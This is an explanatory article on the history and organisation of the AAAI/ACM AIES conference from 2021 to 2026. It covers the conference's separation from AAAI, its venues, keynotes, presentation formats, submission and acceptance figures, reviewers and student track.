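# The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society as a separate event, from 2021

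## What is AIES, and how did it come to be held apart from the main AAAI conference?

The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) is a yearly research meeting on the moral, legal and social consequences of artificial intelligence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) founded it in 2017. AAAI's own yearly conference is among the largest in the field. ACM takes part in AIES through SIGAI, its special interest group on AI. AIES has met nine times, first in New Orleans in February 2018 and most recently in Malmö, Sweden, in October 2026.

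Computer scientists treat conferences as places to publish, whereas researchers in many other disciplines use them to try out work that will later go to a journal. Authors submit complete papers by a fixed deadline, a program committee of other researchers reviews them, and the program co-chairs make the final choice. Accepted papers appear in a volume of proceedings and count towards a computer scientist's career much as journal articles do elsewhere. In the 2021 call for papers, *4th AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, the AIES organisers asked for six to ten pages and promised double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. At least one author of each accepted paper had to register and present it.

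This arrangement is awkward for philosophers and lawyers because some of their journals refuse work already published in proceedings. AIES therefore lets authors publish a one-page abstract with a link to the full paper, so they can still publish the paper in a journal. *AIES 2021* (2021), the contents list in the computer science bibliography dblp, shows five one-page papers, including Pamela Robinson's on moral disagreement and Kate Vredenburgh's on alienation in the workplace.

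The program co-chairs also come from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences and philosophy. In 2021 they were the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, the legal scholar Deirdre Mulligan, the sociologist Marion Fourcade and the philosopher Seth Lazar. The division was slightly different at first. *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018), a retrospective in SIGAI's newsletter, lists the first four chairs as Jason Furman for AI and jobs, Gary Marchant for AI and law, Huw Price for AI and philosophy, and Francesca Rossi for AI itself.

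For its first three years, AIES was a small meeting held alongside the much larger main AAAI conference. ACM SIGAI's *New Conference* (2017) announced that the first AIES would take place in the same week and location as AAAI-18, the main conference of 2018. ACM SIGAI's *AAAI-18* (2018) explained that the societies had "joined forces" because concerns such as biased data, regulation and lost jobs needed ethicists, economists, lawyers and historians as well as engineers. AAAI supplied the logistics, and registration sold out at just over 300 people. In January 2019, AIES met alongside AAAI in Honolulu, with 34 talks and 35 posters over two days. That autumn, Koenig, Das and colleagues (2019) wrote in *ACM SIGAI Activity Report* that SIGAI had co-founded AIES "to fill a scientific void" and that it would meet beside AAAI again in 2020. It did so on 7–8 February at the Hilton Midtown in New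 York, according to AIES's *Call for Papers* for that edition.

### The Vancouver plan and the move to May

The organisers meant to do the same in 2021. *Calendar* (2020), in AAAI's quarterly *AI Magazine*, listed the fourth AIES at the Vancouver Convention Centre on 8–9 February 2021, the last two days of AAAI-21. Two smaller AAAI meetings, one on applications of AI and one on AI education, were scheduled for the same week. The calendar still listed an in-person conference in Atlanta for June 2020, so it was probably compiled before the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted plans.

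By the winter issue of AI Magazine, AIES had moved out of the February week. AAAI (2020) announced that AIES would take place online from 19 to 21 May 2021, with papers due on 15 January. (The call for papers gives 31 January, presumably after an extension.) The magazine's winter *Calendar* (2020) lists AAAI-21 and both smaller meetings as online too, but still between 2 and 9 February. AAAI scheduled workshops for 8 and 9 February, the two days that AIES would have had in Vancouver.

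The reason AIES alone moved is undocumented. AAAI announced the new dates without explanation. In their welcome to the 2021 proceedings, the chairs attributed the online format to Covid-19 but did not mention the change of month or the separation from AAAI. Das, Mattei and colleagues (2020), in *SIGAI Annual Report*, described the pandemic's effects on SIGAI's other conferences, including one cancellation and one hurried move online, but did not discuss AIES 2021. They also left it out of their list of conferences that SIGAI would sponsor in the coming year. This omission may not be significant, since the previous year's list also left out AIES and SIGAI still sponsored AIES 2020.

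The separation seems to have begun as a postponement and later become permanent. AAAI probably decided on it during 2020, since it would be unlikely to print a Vancouver date if it already intended to separate the two meetings. The pandemic is the obvious trigger. For the February 2020 conference, authors submitted papers by 4 November 2019 and received decisions a month later. A February 2021 conference would have needed papers in the autumn of 2020, and a May date gave everyone about three more months.

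AAAI-21 met online in February 2021, and AIES could have met online beside it, so the pandemic did not force the two conferences apart. AIES did not rejoin AAAI afterwards. AAAI scheduled AAAI-22 for Vancouver from 22 February to 1 March 2022, while the University of Oxford's *AI, Ethics, and Society Conference (AIES)* advertised the fifth AIES for 1–3 August 2022 in Oxford. By then somebody had chosen to keep AIES separate, and the reasons for that choice, like those for the first move, are undocumented.

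The same seven people made up AIES's Steering Committee in 2020 and in 2023, after two editions on its own, so the separation was not a breakaway by a new group of organisers. In 2020, Subbarao Kambhampati was listed for AAAI and Sven Koenig for ACM SIGAI.

### The online conference of May 2021

The call described the fourth edition as a "single-track virtual conference", meaning that only one session of talks ran at a time. This was feasible because the programme was small. AIES accepted 106 papers, of which 27 were given as talks and the rest as posters, whereas AAAI-21 had advertised more than 1,800 technical presentations. A separate student track had eight participants, and the proceedings contain seven student abstracts. Lazar was on a panel about the power of online platforms over content. According to AIES's *Registration* page, registration covered both prerecorded material and live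 sessions, and early registration cost $60 for students and $95 to $125 for everyone else.

AIES's keynote speakers were Ifeoma Ajunwa, Timnit Gebru and Arvind Narayanan. Ajunwa, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, discussed how automated decision-making has produced biased results, and asked whether the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice could both explain the problem and suggest a way forward. Her title, "A Veil of Ignorance for Automated Decision-Making", refers to Rawls's best-known thought experiment, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing their place in it.

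Gebru, a co-founder of the organisation Black in AI, had co-led a team on ethical AI at Google until shortly before the talk. According to her conference biography, the company fired her. Her talk criticised the research community. She argued that academics were publishing more and more papers on fairness without addressing the structural causes of unfairness, and that people from the communities they studied suffered the consequences.

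Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, spoke about benchmark datasets, the shared collections of data on which researchers train and compare their systems. These datasets can violate privacy and leave out or misrepresent whole populations. Narayanan argued that a dataset plays at least six roles in research, that the possible harms depend on the role, and that researchers must distinguish the roles to reduce the harms while keeping what is scientifically useful.

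The chairs drew on Rawls again when they set the timetable. An online conference has participants in every time zone, and any hour that is comfortable in California is the middle of the night somewhere else. The chairs wrote that they had made a "somewhat more Rawlsian effort" to help those worst off, rather than scheduling by "utilitarian maximization of convenience for the greatest number". They described accepting a small inconvenience to the majority so that a badly placed minority could gain a lot.

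Suppose a hypothetical conference has 100 participants, 90 in well-placed time zones and 10 in badly placed ones, and each person's inconvenience is given a score. Plan A holds every session during the majority's daytime. Plan B moves some sessions to other times.

| | Each of the 90 | Each of the 10 | Total | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Plan B | 1 | 2 | 110 | 2 |

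A planner who wants the least total inconvenience picks plan A, because 50 is less than 110. Rawls's difference principle allows inequalities only where they benefit the least well off. A planner who borrows that idea looks at the last column instead and picks plan B, which has a higher total but leaves nobody as badly off as the ten people under plan A.

"Somewhat" is a fair qualification, because Rawls meant the principle for a society's basic institutions, not for conference programmes. The contrast with utilitarianism is also less sharp than the chairs made it sound. Utilitarians add up how much each person suffers, not just how many people suffer. If a talk at three in the morning scores 12 instead of 5, plan A's total rises to 120 and the utilitarian prefers plan B too. The two approaches disagree only when the minority bears a real burden that many small ones still outweigh. The chairs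 offered their choices only as "starting points for discussion".

The poster session times give some idea of how the policy worked in practice. AIES's *Poster session 1* ran from 10:00 to 11:00 Pacific time on Wednesday 19 May, starting at 19:00 in Berlin but 3:00 in Canberra, where Lazar's university is. *Poster session 2* began at 15:30 Pacific time that day, which was 8:30 in Canberra and half past midnight in Berlin. *Poster session 5*, on the Friday, started at 9:00 Pacific time, which again suited Europe. Australians therefore got at least one session at a reasonable hour, and Europeans bore much of the inconvenience. Participants in North America had daytime or early-evening hours for all three sessions, so on this evidence the small sacrifice did not fall on them.

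At AAAI-21, three months earlier, AAAI had handled the same problem differently. It divided each main conference day into three blocks, starting at 7:30, 15:30 and 23:30 Pacific time, so almost everyone had at least one block at a waking hour. Each author presented a poster in just one of twelve sessions. This works when nobody expects to see more than a fraction of the programme. At a single-track conference, people are expected to follow all of it, so the organizers have to choose which time zones get sessions at night.

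### What "standalone" means

Since 2021 AIES has been a standalone conference with its own dates and venue, but it has not become independent of AAAI. In 2021 people registered through AAAI's system, paid a lower fee if they belonged to AAAI or ACM, and wrote to an AAAI address for refunds or general questions. Five years later AAAI was still running registration, this time for the conference in Malmö, under its own code of conduct, and it described AIES as one of its flagship conferences. ACM members could still get the member rate, but they had to email AAAI for it because the registration system could not check ACM's membership records.

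The 2026 material names the conference inconsistently. AIES's call for papers is titled *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, without ACM, but uses "AAAI/ACM AIES'2026" further down. The registration site has the short name in its title and "The 9th AAAI/ACM Conference" in its body. AAAI (2026) used both societies' names for the proceedings. The website of AIES's *Organizing Committee* (2026) links to ACM's policies on authorship and peer review, while AAAI holds the copyright.

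Neither society has explained the shorter heading, which may just be loose drafting. It may also reflect a shift in who does the work, since ACM published the 2021 proceedings and AAAI's own press published the 2026 proceedings. The heading is weak evidence that ACM has withdrawn, because AAAI kept ACM's name on the proceedings it published in October 2026.

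## How were the Oxford, Montreal, San Jose and Madrid conferences run?

AIES first met in person as a standalone conference from 1 to 3 August 2022, at Keble College in Oxford. The earlier in-person editions were all in the United States, in New Orleans, Honolulu and New York. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist then at Duke University, and John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, chaired the conference. The program co-chairs were the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz, the lawyer Ryan Calo, the psychologist Martina Mara and the philosopher Annette Zimmermann, so AIES kept roughly the same mix of fields as in 2021.

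### Oxford and Montreal

Nearly everything in Oxford happened inside the college. Talks took place in its theatre, and participants could sleep in college rooms. According to AIES's *Program Guide* (2022), each of the first two days had three invited talks, two one-hour sessions of lightning talks, and an evening reception with posters. Each invited speaker had 45 minutes, plus 15 for questions. The four lightning sessions covered 52 accepted papers, with 12 to 15 in each session, which left four or five minutes per paper.

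One of the six invited talks, Abeba Birhane's "The Limits of Fairness", did not take place. Inioluwa Deborah Raji spoke about moving from audits of algorithms to actual accountability, and Karen Levy about how AI threatens truck drivers and other low-paid workers. The roboticist Ronald Arkin spoke about robots that need to mislead. Bertram Malle discussed what makes artificial agents trustworthy, and Shannon Vallor's talk, "The AI Mirror", had the same title as the book Vallor published two years later.

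The third morning was only for PhD students. Thirty-one of them gave lightning talks in 75 minutes and then stood by their posters for an hour. The conference ended with lunch.

AIES met from 8 to 10 August 2023 at the Palais des congrès, a convention centre in Montreal. Francesca Rossi of IBM, one of the four chairs of the first AIES, was the only conference chair. Marc-Antoine Dilhac of Mila, an AI research institute in the city, was local chair. The program co-chairs were Sanmay Das, Kay Firth-Butterfield, Alex John London and Jenny Davis, who again came from computer science, law, philosophy and the social sciences.

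The organisers changed how authors presented their papers. AIES's *Program Guide* (2023) lists 26 full talks and 40 lightning talks from the main track, all in one room. One session had four full talks in an hour, about 15 minutes each. If the other full talks were as long, each lightning talk had little more than two minutes, about half of what authors had in Oxford. A talk that short mainly serves to draw people to a poster, and every main-track author who gave one also had a place in one of the three poster sessions, where people could ask about the work. With one exception, authors who gave full talks had no poster.

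Students no longer had a separate morning. Their 33 lightning talks were in the same sessions as everyone else's, and the student track met on its own only over lunch on the first day.

The new subject that year was large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November. Zimmermann, a program co-chair the year before, opened the conference with a morning keynote on the rush to deploy generative AI and how to make the pace of deployment a democratic question. Later that day, London moderated a panel called "Large Language Models: Hype, Hope, and Harm" with a physician (Roxana Daneshjou), a philosopher (Atoosa Kasirzadeh), a computer scientist (Kate Larson) and a lawyer (Gary Marchant). Jamie Morgenstern gave the second keynote, on systems that learn from people whose preferences change. Paola Ricaurte Quijano closed the meeting with a talk on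 AI for and by the "majority world", the poorer regions where most people live. A smaller panel discussed AI systems that interact directly with the public.

### San Jose and Madrid

In 2024 AIES moved from August to October, where it has stayed. It met in San Jose, California, from 21 to 23 October. In Das and Green's *AIES-24 Preface* (2024), the program co-chairs thank their host, the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University. Brian Patrick Green, who chaired the conference with Das, is from that university. AIES (2024) scheduled only a welcome reception on campus, on the Sunday evening, and put the conference itself in San Jose's McEnery Convention Center, about five miles away. The organisers did not explain the choice, but they may have needed the space, since AIES accepted 150 papers that year, up from 68 the year before.

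The programme was simpler than Montreal's. It dropped the lightning talks, and students presented only posters. There were ten one-hour sessions, each with four papers and a theme such as "Human-AI Relationships" or "Evaluating Risks and Harms". Some themes were loose. For example, a paper on racial bias in law enforcement was in a session on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that developers adapt to many uses. The three keynote speakers were Diyi Yang of Stanford, David Danks of the University of California San Diego, and danah boyd of Microsoft Research and Georgetown University.

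San Jose also had a roundtable on teaching. *#AIES2024 conference schedule* (Smith, 2024) lists four university teachers and Amanda McCroskery of Google DeepMind as its panellists. One of them, Emanuelle Burton, teaches ethics to computer science students in Chicago and chaired a panel on the same subject in Madrid the next year. Disabled and chronically ill people in computing met over lunch on the first day in San Jose, after similar meet-ups at two other conferences that year.

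The Madrid edition, from 20 to 22 October 2025, was the first in continental Europe. IE University hosted it, with talks in the auditorium and posters on either level 24 or floor −4. The conference co-chairs were Theodore Lechterman, a philosopher at IE, and Kush Varshney of IBM Research. Burton was a program co-chair with the computer scientist Nicholas Mattei and the philosopher Andrés Páez. None of the three was a lawyer or a social scientist, although AIES still said that it drew its program co-chairs from those fields too. San Jose had also had three program co-chairs instead of the usual four, but one of them, Andrea Renda, works on policy.

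Most of these people had worked on an earlier edition. Das went from program co-chair in Montreal to conference co-chair in San Jose, and Varshney made the same move between San Jose and Madrid. Lechterman had helped run the student programme in Oxford and Montreal, and Burton had done so in Oxford and San Jose. The chairs thanked two AAAI staff members, Meredith Ellison and Chesley Grove, in 2023, 2024 and 2025, although the program co-chairs in 2024 and 2025 called AIES an "independent conference".

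Madrid had two keynotes and two panels. AIES's *Program Guide* (2025) describes the policy panel, "Beyond the Brussels Effect", as a comparison of rival ways to govern AI, including company self-regulation, state oversight, and approaches based on rights or public participation. The Brussels effect is the tendency of companies elsewhere to adopt European Union rules because they want to sell in Europe. Lechterman chaired the panel. Maria Eriksson, a panellist who worked at the European Commission's research centre, spoke in a personal capacity.

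Miriam Fernandez of the Open University gave the first keynote, on violence against women through technology, such as stalking and deepfake pornography. In the second, the South African philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem argued that until about 2020 AI ethics had produced many documents of abstract principles but little on how to act on them, and that as researchers then turned to technical methods, people began to talk about safety instead of ethics and risk instead of harm. Ruttkamp-Bloem wanted them to return to why AI ethics matters, and to concentrate on what allows a society to thrive with the technology rather than on regulating it.

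The other novelty was the discussion session. Madrid had four of these, alongside seven ordinary paper sessions. Both kinds lasted 75 minutes and had four papers, but each discussion session also had a named chair, presumably to get the speakers to discuss what their papers had in common. Das chaired one called "Alignment with Whom?". Its papers covered a method for aligning language models with diverse human values, the problem of combining many people's moral views into one, the case against using language models as judges, and a test of whether guardrails satisfy expert users. The authors worked in different fields, but each paper concerns whose judgement an AI system should follow. People could easily have missed that connection if each paper had only had its own round of questions.

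### Which papers got a talk

The counts of main-track papers that got a talk at each conference come from the printed programmes. The numbers of accepted papers come from a table in the Madrid guide. The talk lengths are averages and include any time for questions.

| | Accepted papers | Talks of 15 minutes or more | Lightning talks | Share with any talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford 2022 | 79 | 0 | 52 | 66% |
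| Montreal 2023 | 68 | 26 | 40 | 97% |
| San Jose 2024 | 150 | 40 | 0 | 27% |
| Madrid 2025 | 238 | 44 | 0 | 18% |

The number of longer talks rose every year. The share of papers given a talk, shown in the last column, fell steeply after Montreal because more papers were accepted and lightning talks ended. San Jose's 27% was close to the share at the 2021 online conference, where 27 of 106 papers (25%) got a talk.

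The organisers scheduled four hours of main-track talks in Oxford and thirteen and three-quarters in Madrid, or about three minutes per accepted paper in Oxford and three and a half in Madrid. At Oxford's average of 4.6 minutes per talk, Madrid could have fitted in about 179 papers, or 75% of those it accepted. The organisers instead scheduled fewer, longer talks, at almost 19 minutes per paper. They also kept the conference single-track. Giving every accepted paper a talk of that length in the same three days would have required six rooms running at once.

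This left nearly 200 papers in Madrid with only a poster. At many computer science conferences the highest-rated papers get the talks, so authors and hiring committees may treat a talk as a distinction. In the preface, the San Jose program co-chairs tried to prevent this. "One form of presentation is not more prestigious than the other," they wrote, explaining that they had assigned papers to make a coherent and engaging programme. A different team of co-chairs repeated the statement in Madrid.

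The themed sessions fit that account, but the prizes fit it less well. The San Jose preface names four winning papers: a best paper, a best student paper and a runner-up for each. All four are in the list of talks that AIES published. If the chairs had picked 40 of the 150 papers for talks without regard to quality, the probability of this would have been

(40/150) × (39/149) × (38/148) × (37/147) ≈ 0.0045,

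or about 1 in 220. Coincidence is therefore an unlikely explanation. The chairs may have given the winners a talk as a matter of course, or the judges may have looked mainly at papers that already had one. Either way the other 36 talks could still have gone to whichever papers suited a theme, and for most authors the chairs' statement may well be true. But an outsider who took a talk as a sign of quality would not have been entirely wrong.

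### Taking part from a distance

Authors could still present from home in 2022. AIES appointed a virtual experience chair, Wenbin Zhang, and held poster sessions on Zoom for two hours over lunch on the first two days. The sessions began at 13:00 in Oxford, which was 5:00 in California, 8:00 in New York and 20:00 in Beijing. The guide lists 27 different online posters, nine of them on both days. Five of the posters were for papers that also had a lightning talk in the theatre.

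Montreal's programme had no online posters and no virtual experience chair. In San Jose, AIES (2024) emailed links for remote attendance the day before the first talks, but again held no online poster session.

By 2025, AIES explicitly required papers to be presented in person. AIES (2025) sold virtual tickets for Madrid, but presenting authors could not use them, and at least one author of each paper had to pay the in-person rate and present there. AIES (2026) repeated the rule for Malmö, and AAAI stated on the registration site: "Remote presentation of accepted papers is not permitted."

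Early virtual registration cost $95 for AAAI or ACM members and $60 for student members in both 2025 and 2026, no more than for the online conference of 2021. The early in-person rate rose from $350 to $400 for members and from $225 to $250 for student members. A student member who had to present in Malmö paid $190 more than one who only watched online, not counting travel.

The organisers encouraged people to come because, they said, the experience would be richer. This is plausible, especially for posters, which depend on strangers stopping to talk. But the rule is hard on authors who cannot travel. AIES warned people coming to Malmö that a visa could take 45 days or longer, and it issued invitation letters only to people who had already paid. AAAI accepted refund requests until 14 September, four weeks before the conference, and kept $50 of each refund. An author who applied for a visa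 on 1 August and waited 45 days would have heard on 15 September, a day after the refund deadline.

In 2021 the chairs planned the timetable around the worst-placed participants, who were then people in awkward time zones. Since 2025 the worst-placed authors have been those who cannot get to the venue. A virtual ticket lets them watch talks but not give their own. A co-author with the right passport can present instead, but a sole author has nobody to send.

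### Malmö, October 2026

The ninth AIES took place from 12 to 14 October 2026, and AIES's *Sponsorship Opportunities* (2026) lists Malmö Live as the venue. AIES lists Virginia Dignum and Petter Ericson of Umeå University as conference co-chairs. AAAI names four editors of the proceedings, Aylin Caliskan, S. Matthew Liao, Mirko Schäfer and Daniel Schiff. Caliskan was a program co-chair and the others probably were too, which would mean a return to four program co-chairs. The format was close to Madrid's. Smith (2026), in *What's on the programme at #AIES2026?*, lists six paper sessions and four discussion sessions, one session fewer than the year before. The conference website also has a page for student lightning talks, which San Jose and Madrid did not have. There were four keynotes instead of two. Sandra Wachter spoke on how geopolitics, deregulation and hype threaten human rights, Stefan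 Larsson on governing AI in the Nordic public sector, Irina Shklovski on the limits of "responsible AI", and Tadayoshi Kohno on lessons for AI ethics from 25 years of research on computer security. Dignum moderated the only panel, "Who Sets the Terms? AI Governance as Geopolitics", whose members included Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament.

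## How much has AIES grown, and has it become harder to get in?

Submissions to AIES more than tripled, from 237 for Montreal in 2023 to 748 for Madrid in 2025, but the share accepted barely changed. The first three columns of figures below come from a table of every edition to date, which the Madrid program co-chairs published in AIES's *Program Guide* (2025). The other three columns are calculated from those figures.

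| Year | Submitted | Accepted | Program committee | Acceptance rate | Change in submissions | Submissions per committee member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 162 | 61 | 44 | 38% | – | 3.7 |
| 2019 | 220 | 70 | 88 | 32% | +36% | 2.5 |
| 2020 | 211 | 71 | 80 | 34% | −4% | 2.6 |
| 2021 | 278 | 106 | 93 | 38% | +32% | 3.0 |
| 2022 | 235 | 79 | 163 | 34% | −15% | 1.4 |
| 2023 | 237 | 68 | 139 | 29% | +1% | 1.7 |
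| 2024 | 468 | 150 | 219 | 32% | +97% | 2.1 |
| 2025 | 748 | 238 | 690 | 32% | +60% | 1.1 |

The submission figures for 2024 and 2025 exclude "a handful" of papers that the chairs rejected without sending them to reviewers. The chairs did not say whether the earlier figures also exclude such papers. The effect is probably small. If the chairs rejected ten papers this way in 2025, counting them would lower the acceptance rate from 31.8% to 31.4%.

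The table lists 61 accepted papers for 2018, but the chairs wrote 57 in the text above it. Their predecessors also wrote 57 in Das and Green's preface for San Jose. With 57, the first year's acceptance rate would be 35%. IE University, the host in Madrid, mentioned more than 275 research teams, at least 37 more than the number of accepted papers. Student presenters may account for most of the difference, since Oxford and Montreal each had just over 30.

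### When the growth came

The first standalone edition received more submissions than the last co-located one, 278 against 211. But it was online, so authors did not have to pay for travel, and 15 months had passed since the previous conference. Most of the increase disappeared the next year. The Oxford and Montreal conferences averaged 236 submissions, only about 10% more than the average for 2019 and 2020, when AIES was still held alongside AAAI.

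Submissions to AIES then rose by 231 in 2024 and by another 280 in 2025. The conference had already held three standalone editions by then, so the growth did not coincide with its becoming a separate event.

### Was Madrid the most competitive year?

Over the three co-located years, AIES accepted 202 of 593 papers, or 34%. Over the five standalone years to 2025, it accepted 641 of 1,966, or 33%. A paper's chance of acceptance has therefore stayed about the same on average, although rejections rose from 169 in 2023 to 510 in 2025. AIES could accept more papers without lengthening the conference because most accepted papers were presented only as posters.

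The Madrid conference accepted 238 of 748 papers, or 32%. That is higher than Montreal's 29% and exactly the same rate as Honolulu's in 2019, when 70 of 220 were accepted. By acceptance rate, then, the Madrid co-chairs, Lechterman and Varshney, were wrong to write that the programme had undergone "the most competitive selection procedure to date".

The claim would be barely true if submissions were counted differently. The Madrid guide prints a number beside each paper, apparently assigned on submission, and one of these numbers is 833. If AIES had received 833 papers, its acceptance rate would have been 28.6%, compared with Montreal's 28.7%. However, AIES (2026) asked authors to register an abstract a week before the paper was due. If Madrid did the same, many of the 85 extra numbers probably belong to abstracts that never became papers. Montreal's total of 237 presumably leaves such abstracts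 out, so counting them for Madrid would be unfair.

The co-chairs may have meant that more papers were competing than ever before, which is true. Acceptance rates are also a poor guide to difficulty when the mix of submissions changes. Despite the similar rates, a good paper would have had a better chance in Madrid than in Montreal if most of the new papers were weak, and a worse chance if most were strong. AIES has not published the review scores that might show which was the case.

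### Reviewers

The program committee grew even faster than submissions, from 139 people in 2023 to 690 in 2025. If every paper got three reviews, which is common at computer science conferences, each committee member would have written an average of nine reviews in 2021 and between six and seven in 2024.

Madrid's committee had 648 ordinary members and 42 senior ones. At many conferences, senior members oversee other members' reviews and recommend a decision to the chairs. If they did so in Madrid, each ordinary member would have written three or four reviews, and each senior member would have overseen about 18 papers.

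A lighter load should give reviewers more time for each paper, and a larger committee makes it easier to find, say, a lawyer for a paper on liability. But even if everyone from the 2024 committee had returned, 471 of the 690 reviewers would not have served the year before. New reviewers may not share a standard for what AIES should accept, particularly when they come from different disciplines.

These are also counts of committee members, who may not all have written reviews. In their preface, Das and Green thank 219 San Jose committee members but list only 195. The other 24 may have dropped out or been left off the list by mistake.

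For the 2026 conference in Malmö, the organisers recruited at least some reviewers through an open call. *AIES 2026 invites PC members!*, a notice on the Association of Internet Researchers' mailing list, invited people to nominate themselves or a colleague as a reviewer or senior member.

### The proceedings and the size of Malmö

ACM published the proceedings through 2023. AAAI Press took over with the San Jose papers in 2024, according to dblp's *AIES 2024* (2024). AAAI's *Archives* lists those papers in one issue and student abstracts in a second. The Madrid papers filled three issues of 1,000, 1,010 and 934 pages. The third also contains some student abstracts, and more are in a fourth.

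AAAI calls these issues "Main Track I", "Main Track II" and "Main Track III", but they are consecutive volumes, not separate themes or levels of quality. For the 2026 proceedings, AAAI arranged the papers alphabetically by first author and started a new volume when one was full. A paper on models that score workers (first author Ababneh) therefore comes just before one on machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model, as political protest (first author Abbas).

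AIES and AAAI do not appear to have published the number of submissions, acceptances or reviewers for Malmö. The number of accepted papers can be estimated from the proceedings, because AAAI gives each paper a serial number online:

| 2026 volume | First serial number | First page | Papers, if no number was skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track I | 43117 | 2 | 67 |
| Main Track II | 43184 | 804 | 60 |
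| Main Track III | 43244 | 1514 | 57 |
| Main Track IV | 43301 | 2220 | at least 20 |

So the first three volumes hold 184 papers. AAAI lists a paper by Parisa Suchdev and Juniper Lovato as the twentieth in the fourth volume, or number 204 overall. The papers after it have either Suchdev or someone later in the alphabet as first author.

The San Jose committee list gives a rough idea of how many papers that would be. It is also alphabetical, and its members work in the same field. Of its 195 names, 164 (84%) come before Suchdev. If first authors in Malmö had a similar spread of surnames, the total would be

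204 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 243.

Malmö therefore probably had around 240 main-track papers, almost the same as Madrid. The page numbers support this estimate. The first three volumes each have 700 to 800 pages, so four such volumes would hold about as much as Madrid's three. Some of the papers are only two-page extended abstracts.

If the estimate is right, the number of accepted papers stopped growing in 2026. This does not show whether AIES became harder to get into. If authors submitted 748 papers again, the acceptance rate was still about 32%. If submissions rose by another 60%, to about 1,200, the rate fell to 20%, the lowest in the conference's history.

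### Attendance

The only published attendance figure found for the 2018 to 2026 editions is for 2018, when just over 300 people attended. In its appeal to sponsors for Malmö, AIES described its community as "broad and growing" but gave no figures for the community's size or conference attendance.

Every paper needed an author to present it in person in Madrid. Some authors had more than one paper, but the 238 papers probably brought at least 200 presenters, in addition to the students and everyone who came only to listen.

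The 2018 conference had about five participants for each accepted paper. There is little reason to expect the same ratio in Madrid, where it would mean nearly 1,200 participants. AAAI-18 had already brought AI researchers to New Orleans, and some of them could add AIES to their trip cheaply. Madrid required a separate trip, and people without a paper to present could buy a virtual ticket instead.

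### Why submissions grew

The separate date had brought little growth by 2023, so a later deadline explains the growth somewhat better. The deadline presumably moved when the conference moved to October. For Malmö it was 21 May, nearly four months later in the year than in 2021. The later date may suit academics better, and it gives authors time to revise papers rejected by another conference in early spring and submit them to AIES.

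But the extra time alone cannot account for the increase. San Jose took place about 14 months after Montreal, rather than the usual 12. If authors had kept writing papers at the same rate, the two extra months would have raised submissions from 237 to about 277, but AIES received 468. Submissions rose another 60% for Madrid, only 12 months after San Jose. Resubmissions could have had a more lasting effect, but AIES has not published a count of them.

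The chairs pointed to AI's growing importance. In the San Jose preface, the program co-chairs gave AI's increasing capabilities, its spread into more areas of life, and new regulation as reasons for holding the conference, but not as measured causes of its growth. A year later, Lechterman and Varshney wrote that the "astounding increase in submissions" showed that AI ethics was no longer a niche field. This is a reasonable interpretation, but their only evidence was the increase itself.

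The timing fits the spread of generative AI fairly well. ChatGPT had been out for about eight months when AIES met in Montreal, which left authors little time to plan, carry out and submit a study. By 2024 they had had more than a year. But AIES also changed its month and publisher in 2024, so that year's jump cannot confidently be attributed to generative AI. Madrid's increase is better evidence, because the month and publisher stayed the same.

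Judging by the titles of accepted papers, new research on generative AI accounted for only part of the growth. Of the first 50 papers listed in the Madrid guide, 12 mention language models, image generators or generative AI in their titles. Another six or so are probably also about these subjects, which would bring the share to about 36%. If the whole programme was similar, Madrid had roughly 150 papers on other subjects, more than twice as many as Montreal accepted in total. The first 50 are not a random sample, but they would have to be very unrepresentative for that conclusion to be wrong.

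Generative AI could still have contributed indirectly to the rest of the growth. ChatGPT brought the risks of AI into public debate, which may have led more people to study older problems such as biased datasets and automated decisions about workers. Language models also make papers on any subject quicker to write. Either effect could be large, but AIES has published nothing that would distinguish between them.

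## Who takes part in AIES, and what do they study?

Researchers present at AIES through the main track, which accepts full papers from anyone, or the student track, which accepts applications from PhD students. The main track's rules have changed only slightly since 2021, and some of the changes help people outside computer science.

### Full papers and abstracts

By 2024 AIES had dropped its six-page minimum for papers but kept the ten-page maximum. It also gave authors an extra page for optional statements about ethical considerations, the possible harms of their research, and their own background and standpoint. Review has stayed double-blind.

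The option to publish only a one-page abstract has become more useful to philosophers and lawyers. In 2021 AIES rejected papers that a journal had already accepted, and didn't make clear whether authors could submit papers still under review at a journal. The 2024 rules welcomed papers under review at a journal if the authors chose the abstract option, so a philosopher can now send the same work to a journal and to AIES at once. Reviewers treat these papers like any others, and the authors promise that the link to the full paper will work for at least two years. AIES published five one-page papers in 2021, which suggests that few people used the option at first.

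The 2024 rules also banned text written by language models, except where a paper analyses that text as part of an experiment. Authors may still use a model to edit their own writing. This rule is hard to enforce because reviewers cannot easily tell edited text from generated text. In 2026 AIES kept the ban and added penalties for plagiarism, whether or not the author used a language model. AAAI can retract the paper, inform the author's employer and bar the author from its meetings.

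### PhD students

The student track is mainly a way to bring PhD students to the conference and introduce them to senior researchers. According to AIES's *Call for Papers (Students)* (2026), successful applicants get free registration, a travel stipend, mentoring, and a slot for a lightning talk and a poster. The stipend depends on the student's financial need and the money available. The selectors consider the quality of the research and the applicant's progress, contribution to diversity, and capacity to benefit. Students with a main-track paper have to apply to the student track separately.

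The US National Science Foundation, SIGAI and AAAI helped pay for the student programmes in San Jose and Madrid. The student track grew from eight participants online in 2021 to 31 in Oxford, 34 in Montreal and 42 in Madrid. The main track grew much faster, so the number of students per 100 accepted papers fell from 39 in Oxford to 18 in Madrid. Funding probably limits the number of students, since each extra one adds the cost of a registration and a stipend.

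The student track may be easier to get into than the main track. The Madrid guide lists numbers up to 76 beside the student posters. If these are application numbers, at least 76 students applied and at most 55% were accepted, compared with 32% of main-track papers.

Some students later have full papers at the conference. Jen Semler gave a student talk in Oxford on "Artificial Quasi Moral Agency" and had a main-track poster in Madrid on moral agents. Bhargavi Ganesh presented student work in Montreal on AI governance, then co-wrote a paper for the Madrid conference on how radiologists govern AI informally.

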